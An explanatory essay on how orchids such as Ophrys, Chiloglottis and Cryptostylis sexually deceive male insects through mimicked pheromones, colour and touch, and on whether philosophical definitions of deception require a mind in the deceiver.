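# Sexual deception by orchids and whether a deceiver needs a mind

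## How orchids get male insects to mate with flowers

Sexual deception is a form of pollination in which a flower attracts male insects by imitating the mating signals of females. The male tries to mate with the flower, which biologists call pseudocopulation. Pollen sticks to his body, and he carries it to the next flower he mistakes for a female. He gets neither food nor a mate from the visit. Nearly all the plants that reproduce this way are orchids, and *Plants, Pollinators and Pheromones*, a review of research on plant scents, lists four centres of their diversity: Oceania, Europe, Africa and South America.

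Orchids commonly attract pollinators without rewarding them. In *Beyond the various contrivances by which orchids are pollinated*, Ackerman, Phillips and colleagues (2023) gathered records of how about 2,060 orchid species attract pollinators, and classed 951 (46%) as deceptive. Most of the 951 use food deception, in which the flower looks like one with nectar but has none, and 38% use sexual deception.

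Botanists readily call what these orchids do "deception". In everyday speech, the word describes something one mind does to another, but a plant has no nervous system. Either botanists are using the word loosely, or deceiving does not require a mind. Knowing exactly what happens between the flower and the insect helps decide which.

### One visit, step by step

An orchid flower has three outer sepals and three inner petals. One petal, the labellum, is much larger than the others and often serves as a landing platform. In sexually deceptive species, it is usually the part that the male insect mistakes for a female. The column, at the centre of the flower, combines the male and female organs in a single structure, with the pollen at the top and the sticky stigma, which receives pollen, below it. Cozzolino and Widmer explain in *Orchid diversity* that the pollen grains cling together in packets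 called pollinia, which connect to a sticky pad that glues them to a visiting insect. One good contact can therefore remove a large part of a flower's pollen.

Male insects' visits to *Ophrys*, the bee orchids of Europe and the Mediterranean, are the best described. Paulus, who has run field experiments on these orchids since the 1970s, divides the attraction into scent, sight and touch, in that order (*Speciation, pattern recognition and the maximization of pollination*, 2019).

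Scent attracts the male first, from farther away than sight can. A female bee or wasp ready to mate releases a sex pheromone, a chemical or blend that attracts males of her species. The labellum gives off matching compounds, which draw the male towards the plant and set off mating behaviour once he is close. At close range, he also responds to the flower's appearance. Many *Ophrys* flowers have a dark labellum against pink outer parts, a strong contrast to a bee's eyes. In some species the flower resembles the female more closely. The labellum of the mirror orchid, *Ophrys speculum*, has a shiny blue patch like the female wasp's folded wings and a border of reddish hair like the hair on her body.

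Once the male lands, he is guided by touch. On a real female, he can feel which end is the front from the direction of her body hairs, and he has to do this quickly because other males are after her too. The flower also has hairs, and he takes up a mating position on its labellum. In one group of *Ophrys* species, this position brings his head against the pollinia. In another group, it brings the tip of his abdomen against them. He probes the flower, fails to mate, and leaves with the pollinia stuck to whichever end touched them. If he later tries to mate with another flower of the same species, the pollinia touch its stigma and pollinate the flower.

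So the orchid gains nothing from a male that makes the mistake once. The first visit only loads the pollen, and a male that gave up on flowers after it would carry the pollinia off to no purpose. *Morphological Continua Make Poor Species*, a survey of the genus *Ophrys*, describes the male as "twice believing that he is interacting with a conspecific female", and rates the method as a risky one, less successful than a false promise of nectar and far less successful than real nectar. (How literally to take the verb "believing" is a question that philosophers have argued over, and it comes up again below.)

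Males are harder to fool a second time because they learn. Paulus set a potted *Ophrys* among ten or twelve patrolling males. Nearly all of them tried to mate with its flowers, but within 15 to 30 minutes the landings had stopped. When he swapped in a different plant of the same species, landings rose sharply and then died away again. He could repeat this two or three times before the males lost interest altogether.

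The males remember individual flowers, which is the explanation left after Paulus ruled out two others. When he carried the used plants to males that had never met them, those males responded in full, so the flowers had not stopped producing scent after a visit. To check whether the males had marked the flowers with a repellent, he sliced flowers lengthwise, let the males tire of one set of halves, and then replaced these with the matching halves. Landings did not recover, although halves from a different plant drew the males at once. Paulus thinks the males treat a visited flower as they would a female that had rejected them.

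This memory benefits the orchid by reducing self-pollination. Patterns are nearly identical among flowers on one plant but differ between plants. When Paulus offered two flowers side by side, landings divided roughly one to two if both came from the same plant and one to nine if they came from different plants. A male that has learned to avoid one flower will therefore tend to avoid others on the same stem and carry the pollen to another plant. He does not learn to avoid flowers in general, or not quickly enough.

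### Three orchids and their pollinators

Sexually deceptive orchids are very specialized compared with other flowering plants. In the records of Ackerman and colleagues, they typically have a single known pollinator species. This is because the orchids imitate the sex pheromones of female insects, and a pheromone that attracted males of many species would be of little use to the females that evolved it. Much of the detailed evidence comes from three such pairings of orchid and insect.

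The European orchid *Ophrys sphegodes* attracts males of the solitary bee *Andrena nigroaenea* with a scent that is a blend of common plant waxes. *On the success of a swindle* (Schiestl, 2005) shows one of these males on the flower with pollinia already on its head.

The wasp *Neozeleboria cryptoides* pollinates the Australian orchid *Chiloglottis trapeziformis*. It belongs to a family in which the males fly and the smaller females have no wings. In *Chiloglottis*, a small raised lump on the labellum attracts the males, and a single compound is enough to bring them.

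*Cryptostylis*, the third, is a whole genus of 25 species, five of them Australian. All five depend on one wasp, *Lissopimpla excelsa*, which Australians call the orchid dupe wasp. Phillips, van Kints and colleagues (2025), in *Pollination by sexual deception via pro-pheromone mimicry?*, report that after landing, the male has to reverse awkwardly into the flower until the tip of his abdomen touches the column. In some species, including *Cryptostylis ovata*, the column is underneath the labellum, so he has to move to the underside first. The pollinia stick near the end of his abdomen, an unusual place for orchid pollinia to attach.

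In field trials of *Cryptostylis ovata* that Phillips and colleagues cite, researchers put out small patches of flowers for ten minutes at a time. Of the wasps that landed, 33% tried to mate with the first flower they visited. About three quarters of visitors then left the patch immediately. Among those that stayed, 22% tried to mate with a second flower, and 11% of the few that reached a third tried to mate with that one. Most males that come to a sexually deceptive flower never complete the sequence, whether they are wasps, bees, beetles or gnats. The orchid can still reproduce with so few successes because one pollination can produce many seeds. Paulus estimates that a single *Ophrys speculum* seed capsule contains about 120,000.

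A given orchid species usually has one pollinator, but one insect species can pollinate several orchids, as *Lissopimpla excelsa* does. Males do not always try to mate with the labellum. In the Australian spider orchid *Caladenia robinsonii*, according to *Sexual attraction with pollination during feeding behaviour*, the scent that sexually attracts male wasps comes from the tips of the sepals, and 57% of the wasps that landed tried to mate with those. Wasps transfer pollen when they try to feed at the base of the labellum, as 27% did.

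### How many species do this

Several hundred, in about twenty genera or slightly more. It is hard to be more exact than that, and the reasons are worth knowing.

The number of orchid genera known to use sexual deception has grown as botanists have looked in new places. Jersáková, Johnson and Kindlmann (2006), in *Mechanisms and evolution of deceptive pollination in orchids*, counted 18. Royal Botanic Gardens Victoria's *Sex lives of orchids read like science fiction* gives 20, and Francisco and Ascensão (2024), in *Osmophore Structure and Labellum Micromorphology in Ophrys speculum (Orchidaceae)*, give at least 22. About half of these are Australian. Phillips and colleagues put the Australian total at 11 genera and several hundred species.

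The number of sexually deceptive species is harder to establish. In 2005 Schiestl put it at about 400 described species worldwide. The database of Ackerman and colleagues yields about 360 (38% of the 951 deceptive species), but this figure counts only species that people have studied. The database covers only a tenth of all orchid species, and very unevenly, with about half of Europe's orchids and 8% of those in South America and Mexico.

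Taxonomists who define *Ophrys* species broadly recognise ten, and those who define them narrowly recognise 353. Ackerman and colleagues kept the names the original observers had used, so their total leans towards the narrow definition. When two totals differ widely, the first thing to check is how *Ophrys* species were counted in each.

The true number may be much higher than any of these. Schiestl pointed to *Lepanthes*, a genus of more than 800 species in the American tropics, where sexual deception had just been discovered and might be widespread. If it is, his total of 400 would roughly triple. Outside the orchids, *Genome Assemblies of the Daisy Gorteria diffusa Elucidate the Molecular-Genomic Basis* names only one iris, *Iris paradoxa*, and one South African daisy, *Gorteria diffusa*.

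### How botanists found out

The idea that flowers deceive insects is older than the theory of evolution. In 1793 the German naturalist Christian Konrad Sprengel reported that several orchids contain no nectar. He called them *Scheinsaftblumen*, or sham-nectar flowers, and proposed that they attract insects by deceiving them. Charles Darwin confirmed that the nectar was missing but rejected the explanation because of what it assumed about bees. Schiestl recounts that Darwin found it "utterly incredible" that they would keep going from flower to flower after nectar that was never there.

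Sexual deception by orchids was discovered in the early twentieth century, at about the same time on two continents. Pouyanne, who published with Correvon, watched *Ophrys speculum* and found that its visitors were males of a single wasp species, *Dasyscolia ciliata*, and that they were trying to mate with the flowers. In Australia, the naturalist Edith Coleman reported in 1927 that males of the wasp *Lissopimpla excelsa* did the same on *Cryptostylis*. When she hid the flowers, the wasps still found them, and she concluded that scent was at work along with mimicry. Phillips and colleagues call her conclusion astute and add that chemists have only just begun to identify the compounds responsible. Systematic work on the chemistry began in 1948 with a Swedish research programme on *Ophrys* (Bohman, Weinstein and colleagues, 2020, *Identification of (Z)-8-Heptadecene and n-Pentadecane as Electrophysiologically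 Active Compounds in Ophrys insectifera*).

In *Deceived by Orchids* (Cambridge University Press, 2017), the historian Jim Endersby suggests why the discovery took so long. In the decades after Darwin's book on orchids, popular writers such as Grant Allen and H. G. Wells turned his botany into stories about scheming and murderous plants. Endersby argues that only then could anyone see that a plant might outwit an insect. His argument is hard to test because it concerns what people could imagine, and the several botanists who made the discovery may just have watched flowers more patiently than others had. But if he is even partly right, observers had to picture orchids as schemers, which they cannot be, before they could notice that orchids trick insects.

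### Two definitions of deception

The question, then, is whether deception requires any cognition in the one who deceives. Philosophers have given two kinds of answer.

On the intentional account, to deceive is to cause a false belief on purpose. A man deceives a buyer in this sense if he says a rusted car is sound so that the buyer will believe it. The sender, meaning whatever produces the misleading sentence, shape or scent, must have a purpose, and the receiver must end up with a belief. The orchid has no purposes in this sense, and the wasp may well have no beliefs. Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, place the philosophers James Mahon and Thomas Carson among those who concentrate on human deception, and complain that analyses of this type do not easily apply to other organisms.

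Their own definition is a functional account, one that asks what a trait is for and leaves aside what anyone intends. Three terms from the study of mimicry make it easier to state. The model is the thing copied (here the female insect), the mimic is the thing that copies it (the flower), and the receiver is the one who responds (the male). A trait deceives, according to Artiga and Paternotte, if its function is to cause in the receiver the same representational state that the model would cause, but with false content, by being a partial copy of the model. That packs in four conditions:

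1. The trait resembles a model, though not perfectly.
2. Producing a certain state in the receiver, through that resemblance, is what the trait is *for*. It is not a side effect or an accident.
3. The state is the one that the model itself would have produced.
4. When the mimic produces it, the state is false.

For *Ophrys sphegodes*, the claim would be that the flower's scent, a partial copy of a female bee's, has the function of putting the male into the state that a female's scent would put him in. That state amounts to something like "receptive female here", and it is false because there is a flower there and no female.

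The orchid's copy of a female bee is partial, because a perfect copy, identical down to the DNA, would be another bee. The flower has to resemble the female to the male's senses, so it does not matter if a human can tell the two apart at a glance.

Artiga and Paternotte's account depends mostly on the idea of function. They suggest that in orchids and fireflies, functions probably come from natural selection, meaning that the trait exists because of what it did for earlier generations. In human speech, functions may come from the speaker's intentions. Their example is Bill Clinton's denial of sexual relations with "that woman". It copies what an honest speaker would say, and its function is to produce the same state in the listener, except that the state is false. An ordinary lie therefore counts as deception on both accounts, but the accounts disagree about the orchid.

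A representational state is an inner state that is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate. Artiga and Paternotte use the term very broadly, so the state need not be a belief or involve concepts, and the male need not notice that the flower and the female are alike.

If deception requires false content, some mimics do not count as deceivers. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste bad. A bird that sees one cannot tell which species it is, but on Artiga and Paternotte's view the resemblance only keeps part of the truth from the bird and does not give it false information, so this mimicry is not deception.

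This definition omits two conditions that many people would expect. The receiver need not end up worse off. On this view, the flower deceives the male wasp by causing his error, whether he loses time, sperm or nothing at all. The sender also needs no mental state, only a trait with a certain function, which a plant can have.

The receiver, however, must have representational states, because a creature without them cannot be in a false one and so cannot be deceived. Artiga and Paternotte accept this even for bacteria, which communicate and sometimes seem to mislead one another. On their view, bacteria can deceive each other if they have some minimal form of cognition, but otherwise they only appear to.

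## What the flower copies, and how exact the copy is

The first of Artiga and Paternotte's conditions is resemblance. Whether a sexually deceptive orchid resembles the female insect depends mostly on the chemistry of its scent. Vereecken (2011) describes two kinds of experiment that show this. Males keep approaching *Ophrys* flowers behind mesh or velvet, which lets the scent through and hides the rest, and they regularly try to mate with small plastic beads that carry a synthetic version of the scent.

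### How to show that a scent is a copy

*Ophrys* flowers give off more than a hundred volatile compounds, most of them common in plants and animals. According to Paulus, early comparisons between the flowers' compounds and those of their pollinators found no match. The chemist Anna-Karin Borg-Karlson suggested that the flowers made only "second-class" attractants, weaker than the insects' own.

Those comparisons went wrong because they included everything the flower produced, and the male ignores most of it. Chemists now use his antenna to identify the compounds he can smell. They wash the labellum in a solvent, or trap the air around the flower, and feed the sample into a gas chromatograph, a long heated tube from which the compounds emerge one after another. Each compound reaches a chemical detector and, at the same moment, a male's antenna wired to an amplifier. If the voltage across the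 antenna jumps, he can smell that compound.

A mass spectrometer then breaks the molecules into fragments and weighs them, which helps to identify the compound. The chemists make the compound in the laboratory, put it on a dummy, and take the dummy to a place where males are looking for females. Franke, Ibarra and colleagues (2009), in *The discovery of 2,5-dialkylcyclohexan-1,3-diones*, call this field test the final essential step. The test shows that the compound attracts males. To show that the flower has copied the female, chemists must also find that she produces the compound.

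Any of these steps can mislead. Perkins, Hayashi and colleagues (2023), in *The volatile chemistry of orchid pollination*, a review of the whole field, give examples:

- The method of sampling affects what turns up. In *Ophrys insectifera*, solvent brought out long-chain hydrocarbons that the male's antenna could detect, while another team, using a fibre that absorbs scent, found shorter ones that it could also detect.
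- Different molecules can look the same to the instruments. One attractant from the Australian orchid *Drakaea micrantha* had a near-double that chemists could separate from it only after trying four different chromatograph columns.
- An antenna may respond to a compound that has no effect on what the male does, or that puts him off.
- Even success in the field is not proof of identity, because a close chemical relative of the real attractant may work about as well.

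Even when a flower does copy the female's scent, chemists may not have identified all the ingredients. One *Ophrys* orchid and the female of the bee it deceives, *Eucera kullenbergi*, share 20 compounds that the male can smell. Synthetic blends of these compounds attracted more males than an unscented control did, but fewer than extracts of the flower or of the female, so the blends either lacked something or had the wrong proportions.

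### A blend of ordinary waxes

The first convincing result came from studies of *Ophrys sphegodes* and its pollinator, the bee *Andrena nigroaenea*. Schiestl, Ayasse and colleagues (1999) reported it in a two-page *Nature* paper, *Orchid pollination by sexual swindle*. Schiestl, Ayasse and Paulus (2000) followed with a longer paper, *Sex pheromone mimicry in the early spider orchid (Ophrys sphegodes)*.

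In the first tests, male bees reacted significantly more to dummies carrying extracts from either the body surface of virgin females or the orchid's labellum than to odourless dummies. Whatever sets off mating behaviour must therefore be on the surface of both the bee and the flower.

The male's antenna responded to several classes of compound in these extracts, including alkanes, alkenes, aldehydes and esters. Alkanes are chains of carbon atoms with hydrogen attached. Alkenes are the same except for a double bond in the chain. Most of the alkanes and alkenes occurred in similar proportions in the bee and the orchid.

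Tests with synthetic blends then separated the effects of the alkenes and alkanes. Alkenes brought significantly more approaches and pounces. Alkanes without alkenes did no better than an odourless dummy, although the males could smell them. The two together attracted the most males, and Schiestl and colleagues concluded that the mixture is both the bee's sex pheromone and the scent that gets males to mate with the orchid. Paulus, who worked on the project, counts 16 compounds in the decisive blend, while Perkins and colleagues count 14 hydrocarbons. The counts may differ because Paulus includes compounds other than hydrocarbons, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

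The orchid's leaves contain mostly the same compounds as its labellum, but in different proportions. These compounds are plant waxes, similar to those on the surfaces of most plants, and they presumably kept the plant from drying out long before they attracted any bee. So the flower copies the female by matching the proportions of her compounds, not by producing a special substance. A list of the compounds without their amounts would miss the resemblance altogether, which may be part of why the early comparisons found nothing.

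The position of the double bond also matters. In *Ophrys sphegodes*, the active alkenes have it at the ninth, eleventh or twelfth carbon. In *Ophrys exaltata*, which attracts males of a different bee, *Colletes cunicularius*, the most attractive alkenes have it at the seventh. The floral compound linalool draws *C. cunicularius* males from a distance but rarely gets them to try to mate. The hydrocarbons do that once the males are close.

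The closest match may be in the mirror orchid, *Ophrys speculum*, which uses quite different chemicals. The flower and the female wasp share eight compounds that the male can smell. Two of these are acids that come in two mirror-image forms. In both the orchid and the wasp, the ratio of the two forms is about six to four, and synthetic blends needed that ratio to attract males strongly.

The flower of *Ophrys sphegodes* still resembles a female bee after pollination, but its scent shifts from that of an available female toward that of a mated one. After mating, a female *Andrena nigroaenea* produces more of an ester called farnesyl hexanoate, which makes her less attractive to males. The flower's output of the same ester rises sharply after pollination. When researchers added it to unpollinated flowers, males lost much of their interest. The ester was also one of the compounds that triggered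 a response in the male's antenna in the original study, so an antennal response alone does not show that a compound attracts males.

### A single unusual compound

The orchid *Chiloglottis trapeziformis* copies a single compound made by females of the wasp *Neozeleboria cryptoides*. When chemists ran the flower's scent past a male's antenna, the antenna responded only to that compound. In *The Chemistry of Sexual Deception in an Orchid-Wasp Pollination System* (2003), Schiestl, Peakall and colleagues identified it as 2-ethyl-5-propylcyclohexan-1,3-dione, a ring of six carbon atoms with two short side chains. Nobody had found the compound in nature before, and they named it chiloglottone.

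Both the flower and the wasp contain too little chiloglottone for the standard method of working out an unfamiliar structure, which needs at least a thousand times as much material as a mass spectrometer does. The chemists had to compare its fragment weights and infrared spectra with those of compounds they had made themselves. They could be confident of the answer partly because synthetic chiloglottone attracted male wasps in the field as effectively as orchid extracts, whole flowers and female wasps did.

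The wasps' way of mating helps explain how one compound can have such a strong effect. Franke and colleagues report that a wingless female spends most of her adult life underground. When she is ready to mate, she climbs onto a plant or into the leaf litter and releases her pheromone. Males arrive within seconds, and the first to reach her picks her up and flies off with her. A male that stopped to check her other features would often lose her to one that did not.

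The evidence for a copy is very good in *Chiloglottis trapeziformis* and weaker in some of its relatives. Perkins and colleagues report six related chiloglottones across eleven species of the genus, with each species using one or two. *Chiloglottis pluricallata* combines two of them in a ratio of about one to five. But in 2009, Franke and colleagues could not yet confirm that the females of the relevant wasps produced the second and third chiloglottones, because these females live underground and are extremely hard to find. They predicted that the females would make the same compounds.

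Chemists compared the scent of *Chiloglottis trapeziformis* directly with that of the female wasp it mimics. For some of its relatives, they had only the flower's scent and the males' response to it. That response supports the sensible idea that the females produce the same scent, but this remains a prediction.

### A scent that may finish forming in the air

*Cryptostylis ovata* took longer to explain. By 2019, chemists knew that an acid from its flowers attracted males of the orchid dupe wasp, *Lissopimpla excelsa*. The males flew up to the source but almost never landed. Since some males try to mate with real flowers, something besides the acid had to be involved.

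To find which parts of the flower attract males, Phillips and colleagues cut eight flowers into four parts each and offered every part separately in three-minute trials. The tip of the labellum averaged 4.2 responses per trial and the centre 3.5, while the base of the labellum and the sepals and petals each averaged fewer than two. Males tried to mate with both the tip and the centre. This is an unusually large attractive area, since in most sexually deceptive orchids it is one small spot.

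The attractive parts contained two alkenes, 8-tricosene and 8-pentacosene, with 23 and 25 carbon atoms. The first was the most prominent alkene in female wasps. Adding both to the acid produced landings and some mating attempts, but the amounts needed were so large that the researchers guessed the alkenes were precursors of a stronger attractant.

Oxygen in the air can split an alkene's carbon chain at the double bond. The pieces are aldehydes, which evaporate more readily than the alkenes do. 8-tricosene yields octanal, with 8 carbons, and pentadecanal, with 15. 8-pentacosene yields octanal and heptadecanal, which has 17. Phillips and colleagues put these aldehydes on red plastic models of the flower and watched how the wasps responded.

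| Scent on the model flower | Trials | Approached only | Landed | Tried to mate, out of those that landed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid alone | 12 | 21 | 1 | 0 |
| Alkenes alone | 12 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Aldehydes alone | 12 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Acid with a large amount of alkenes | 19 | 23 | 14 | 2 |
| Acid with a trace of aldehydes | 12 | 19 | 27 | 8 |

The acid seems to attract the males, and the aldehydes seem to get them to land and try to mate. Neither has much effect without the other. With both, about 30% of the males that landed tried to mate, close to the 33% at real flowers.

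That percentage deserves some caution because it comes from 8 wasps out of 27. The figure for the blend of acid and alkenes, the standard of comparison throughout, varied between 13% and 27% from one set of trials to another. The landings are better evidence. There were about three times as many per trial with the aldehydes as with the alkenes, a significant difference, even though the researchers used roughly a thousandth as much aldehyde as alkene. The trials of the acid alone are harder to compare with the others because they took place almost a year later, and wasp activity varied a good deal even between days. But they agree with the earlier work, which also found that the acid brought males close but no further.

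Phillips and colleagues propose that the alkenes are pro-pheromones, precursors that become a pheromone only after something outside the animal changes them. Sawflies, cockroaches and some other insects are known to attract mates this way, and leaf waxes in poplar and maize also break down into aldehydes. If the orchid does the same thing, the flower makes the same precursors as the female, and exposure to air turns them into the pheromone. This would be the first known case of a plant mimicking a pro-pheromone.

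The flower's chemistry only partly fits the proposal. The researchers found a little pentadecanal in the attractive tissue and traces of heptadecanal, but no octanal, which both alkenes should produce. Octanal is the smallest of the three molecules and may evaporate before anyone can collect it. Female wasps had traces of all three aldehydes, but only three females were sampled.

Nobody has yet shown that the aldehydes on the flower come from its alkenes. The flower might make them directly. Phillips and colleagues suggest comparing flowers of different ages, since older ones have been exposed to air and sun for longer. They also suggest coating flowers with antioxidants, which should make the flowers less attractive to wasps if the aldehydes do come from alkenes. Studying which genes are active in the flower could show whether it can make aldehydes itself. It is also unclear whether the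 wasp needs these particular aldehydes or would respond to others alongside the acid.

None of this much affects the case for resemblance. The male meets aldehydes that a female also carries, and he tries to mate, whether the flower or the air produces them. The alkenes match less closely. 8-Pentacosene is one of the flower's two main alkenes but is barely present in the female. She has a second alkene, 6-tricosene, that the researchers did not report finding in the flower.

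### What shape, colour and touch add

Some males try to mate with a scented bead, so the attempt does not require a detailed likeness to the female's body, at least in the species that researchers have tested with beads. The usual dummy for the family of wasps that pollinates *Chiloglottis* is a black bead four millimetres across, with no head, legs or hair.

Unlike a bead, a flower has to be pollinated, so it must hold the male where his body meets the column. A feature that adds nothing to the attraction may still matter for that. The raised lump on the *Chiloglottis* labellum is both the source of the scent and the part that the male seizes as if it were a female. (Phillips and colleagues cite a 2016 study of flower shape by de Jager and Peakall for the source of the scent.) Scent and shape work together, so it would be a mistake to rank one against the other.

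Phillips and colleagues chose a model flower for *Cryptostylis* because a bead would have been far too small. Female orchid dupe wasps have wings and are about as large as the males, which measure 15 to 30 millimetres. The model gave the wasps a realistic place to land. They put every scent on the same red plastic model, so the trials cannot show how much its shape or colour contributed.

Gaskett and Herberstein (2010), in *Colour mimicry and sexual deception by Tongue orchids (Cryptostylis)*, measured the light reflected by four *Cryptostylis* species and by female orchid dupe wasps. Both mainly reflect red and orange. The females' wings also reflect ultraviolet, as do raised bumps on two of the orchid species. The orchids and the females are different colours to a person, but they were effectively identical when the researchers plotted the measurements on a standard map of colour as bees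 and wasps see it.

The colours therefore match as the male sees them. The match on the map shows that he probably could not tell the two apart by colour, but not that colour makes him more likely to land. Many sexually deceptive orchids are red, green or white, and Gaskett and Herberstein point out that these colours may be hard for bees and wasps to tell from the background. Two things that a male can hardly see will look alike to him even if neither imitates the other.

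Paulus lists several groups of *Ophrys* species that share a pollinator and tend to look alike, even though they are not close relatives within the genus. For instance, *Ophrys insectifera*, *Ophrys cilicica* and *Ophrys regis-ferdinandii* all attract *Argogorytes* wasps, and all have a flower shape that is unusual for *Ophrys*. This suggests that shape matters to the male, since it would otherwise be odd for orchids that are not closely related to share a shape when they share a pollinator.

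Yet some of what the male sees seems not to affect his attraction to the flower. In *Ophrys arachnitiformis*, the outer parts of the flower are white on some plants and green on others. The two forms have the same active scent and attract bees equally, and bees are no less attracted when the outer parts are missing. The colour of the labellum may still matter in this species, since the labellum is the part that males mistake for a female.

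Touch is the least understood. The labellum's hairs help position the male, but it is unknown whether a given orchid's hairs copy those of a particular bee species. Paulus says that neither experiments nor electron microscope studies have produced enough evidence, and that the feel of the hairs may work only together with chemicals on them.

### Better than the original

Paulus describes the scents of flower and female as precisely identical. Choice tests with *Ophrys speculum* support him, since males found the flowers about as attractive as virgin females. That result contradicts Borg-Karlson's idea of second-class attractants. But a flower can be as attractive as a female without being identical to her, and in two other orchids the flower differs from the female in a way that makes it more attractive than she is.

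*Chiloglottis trapeziformis* lures males with a single molecule that the female also makes, but the flower makes much more of it. Schiestl, summarising work he published in 2004, reports that a flower produces up to 100 times as much chiloglottone as a female, and that the flowers are significantly larger than females. The males prefer larger females and larger amounts of scent. Biologists call such a lure a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated version of a natural trigger that gets a stronger response than the natural one.

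The exaggeration does not seem to help males recognise the flower as a fake. In another study that Schiestl cites, males could not tell the flowers' odour from the female's pheromone. They apparently take an excess of the right compound as a stronger form of the same signal, perhaps from a larger or closer female.

The other is *Ophrys exaltata*, whose scent differs from the female's in the proportions of its compounds. Its pollinator, the bee *Colletes cunicularius*, lives across much of western Europe, and the females' scent varies from place to place. If a better match always attracted more males, each orchid population should have evolved towards the scent of its local bees. Vereecken and Schiestl (2008), in *The evolution of imperfect floral mimicry*, compared orchids and bees from 15 populations. The orchids did not match their local females exactly, and males responded more strongly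 to the flowers' scent than to that of local females.

The males prefer the flower's scent because it is similar to the local females' but unfamiliar. This departure from an exact copy differs from the one in *Chiloglottis*, since the flower does not have more of any simple quantity. A possible explanation for the preference is that a male that has already had a fruitless encounter with a local female may do better with one that smells new.

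A mimic evolves towards whatever the receiver responds to most, and both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that it steadily improves towards a perfect likeness. The copy will become more exact if the male responds most to the female exactly as she is, but an exact copy is less effective if he prefers something slightly different.

### Copying or pushing a button

One could object that "copy" is the wrong word. If males like strong scents and unfamiliar blends, perhaps the orchid supplies what they like, and its scent has little to do with the female's.

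In 2009, the biologists Martin Schaefer and Graeme Ruxton distinguished two ways in which a plant can attract an animal without rewarding it. In mimicry, the plant resembles a particular model, and the animal responds because it mistakes the plant for that model. In perceptual exploitation, the plant triggers a preference the animal already has, without copying any particular model. A large bright flower with no nectar may attract bees just because bees tend to investigate large bright things. Schiestl makes a similar distinction among orchids that attract pollinators by seeming to offer food. A few resemble one particular nectar-bearing plant nearby, while many just have the showy colours and scents common to flowers in general.

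This distinction is hard to apply to sexual deception because a male's response to his species' pheromone is also a preference he already has. In that sense, every mimic exploits its receiver's senses. The distinction is useful only if it depends on what the preference is for. A male wasp responds to chiloglottone because that is how males of his species find females. When the flower triggers that response, it relies on the male's way of finding females, even though no female is present.

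*The floral illusion*, a 2026 study of a parasitic beetle, shows how researchers can test what a deceptive scent imitates. The beetle's larvae attract bees with compounds common in floral scents, and the researchers had to decide whether the larvae were imitating flowers or female bees. They could not find the compounds in either sex of three bee species. The scent also attracted several distantly related bee species, whereas a sex pheromone should attract only one. They concluded that the larvae imitate flowers.

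*Chiloglottis trapeziformis* is a mimic of its female wasp by the same two tests, because the female makes the same compound, chiloglottone, and it attracts very few kinds of insect. Chiloglottone is also such an unusual molecule that the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and it is hard to see why a wasp would be attracted to it apart from its role in mating.

The compounds in *Ophrys sphegodes* are weak evidence of mimicry on their own. Schiestl and Cozzolino (2008), in *Evolution of sexual mimicry in the orchid subtribe orchidinae*, found alkenes in 18 of the 20 related orchid species they examined, few of which practise sexual deception. *O. sphegodes* counts as a mimic because the proportions of its compounds match the female's and males respond to that pattern.

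The scent of *Cryptostylis ovata* probably belongs with these two, though the female's chemistry is known from three specimens. Its colours copy the female only in part. The red matches hers, and so does the ultraviolet on two of its relatives. But the orchids also have bright yellow pollinia that stand out against the red, and Gaskett and Herberstein suggest that yellow and ultraviolet may attract insects whether or not they resemble the female. The pink outer parts that contrast with the dark labellum in many *Ophrys* flowers are a clearer case of a colour that isn't copied, since no female bee has a pink surround.

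So a single flower can do both. The hundredfold dose of chiloglottone exploits a preference for more of a female's scent, and the same dose of a compound she does not make would presumably do nothing. I interpret the *Ophrys exaltata* result in the same way. The males prefer an unfamiliar scent, provided it is still close enough to a female's.

Under Artiga and Paternotte's definition, a partial copy is enough if the trait produces its effect *through* the resemblance. Without that condition, every attractive flower would count as a copy of something. Field trials test whether the condition is met, because removing the part of the scent that matches the female should then remove the effect. In *Ophrys sphegodes*, males responded to alkanes without alkenes no more than to an odourless dummy. In *Ophrys speculum*, acids in the wrong mirror-image ratio were much less attractive. In *Cryptostylis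 ovata*, no male tried to mate with a model flower that carried only the acid.

The exaggerated and deviant scents also pass this test. A male may respond more strongly to a *Chiloglottis* flower than to a real female, but he still responds by trying to mate. If his inner state is about anything, it is about a female who is not there, even if she seems larger or less familiar than usual.

Whether showy flowers with no nectar and no particular model count as deceptive depends on how general a model can be. If "flowers with nectar" can serve as a model, these flowers are partial copies of it. If a model has to be a particular species, they copy nothing, so on this definition they do not deceive the bees that visit them and find no nectar. The problem mostly doesn't arise for sexually deceptive orchids, because the sex pheromone they copy belongs to a particular species.

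Resemblance can also come about by accident. Where *Ophrys arachnitiformis* and *Ophrys lupercalis* grow together, they produce hybrids whose scent is a new mixture of the parents' scents. *Hybrid floral scent novelty drives pollinator shift in sexually deceptive orchids* describes an experiment in which cut hybrid flowers were offered to five species of solitary bee flying at the same time of year. Only males of one species, *Andrena vaga*, took an interest, and they visited the flowers frenetically. The mixture that attracts them may well resemble the scent of their females, but a first-generation hybrid has no ancestors that gained anything by attracting *Andrena vaga*. Its scent could be as good a copy as any in the genus without having the function of misleading that bee.

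## Whether misleading the insect is what the flower is for

Artiga and Paternotte's second condition requires that the function of a deceptive trait be to produce a certain state in the receiver, which excludes accidents like the hybrid's scent. Whether an established species such as *Ophrys sphegodes* meets this condition depends on what a function is and how the orchid came to have its scent.

### Two theories of function

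A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Doctors can use the noise, but nobody thinks that hearts are for thumping. According to the selected-effect theory of function, hearts are for pumping blood because hearts exist today as a result of that effect. Pumping, unlike the noise, kept earlier animals alive long enough to breed.

Ruth Millikan developed one version of the theory in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and Karen Neander another in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991). Roughly, a trait has the function of producing some effect if:

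- earlier members of the lineage had the trait, and it produced that effect in at least some of them;
- the effect helped them leave more descendants than rivals without the trait;
- this is part of the reason the trait exists today.

Neander wanted to capture what biologists mean by "function", and tied it to natural selection. Millikan was defining a technical term that covers words and learned behaviour as well as organs, so her definition allows functions that come from training.

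Neither version requires a trait to succeed often. Millikan's example is sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs even though hardly any do, because the few that did are the reason there are sperm now. Similarly, most of the males that come to an orchid flower never complete the sequence that pollinates it. A flower that no male visits still has its function but fails to perform it, as a diseased heart does.

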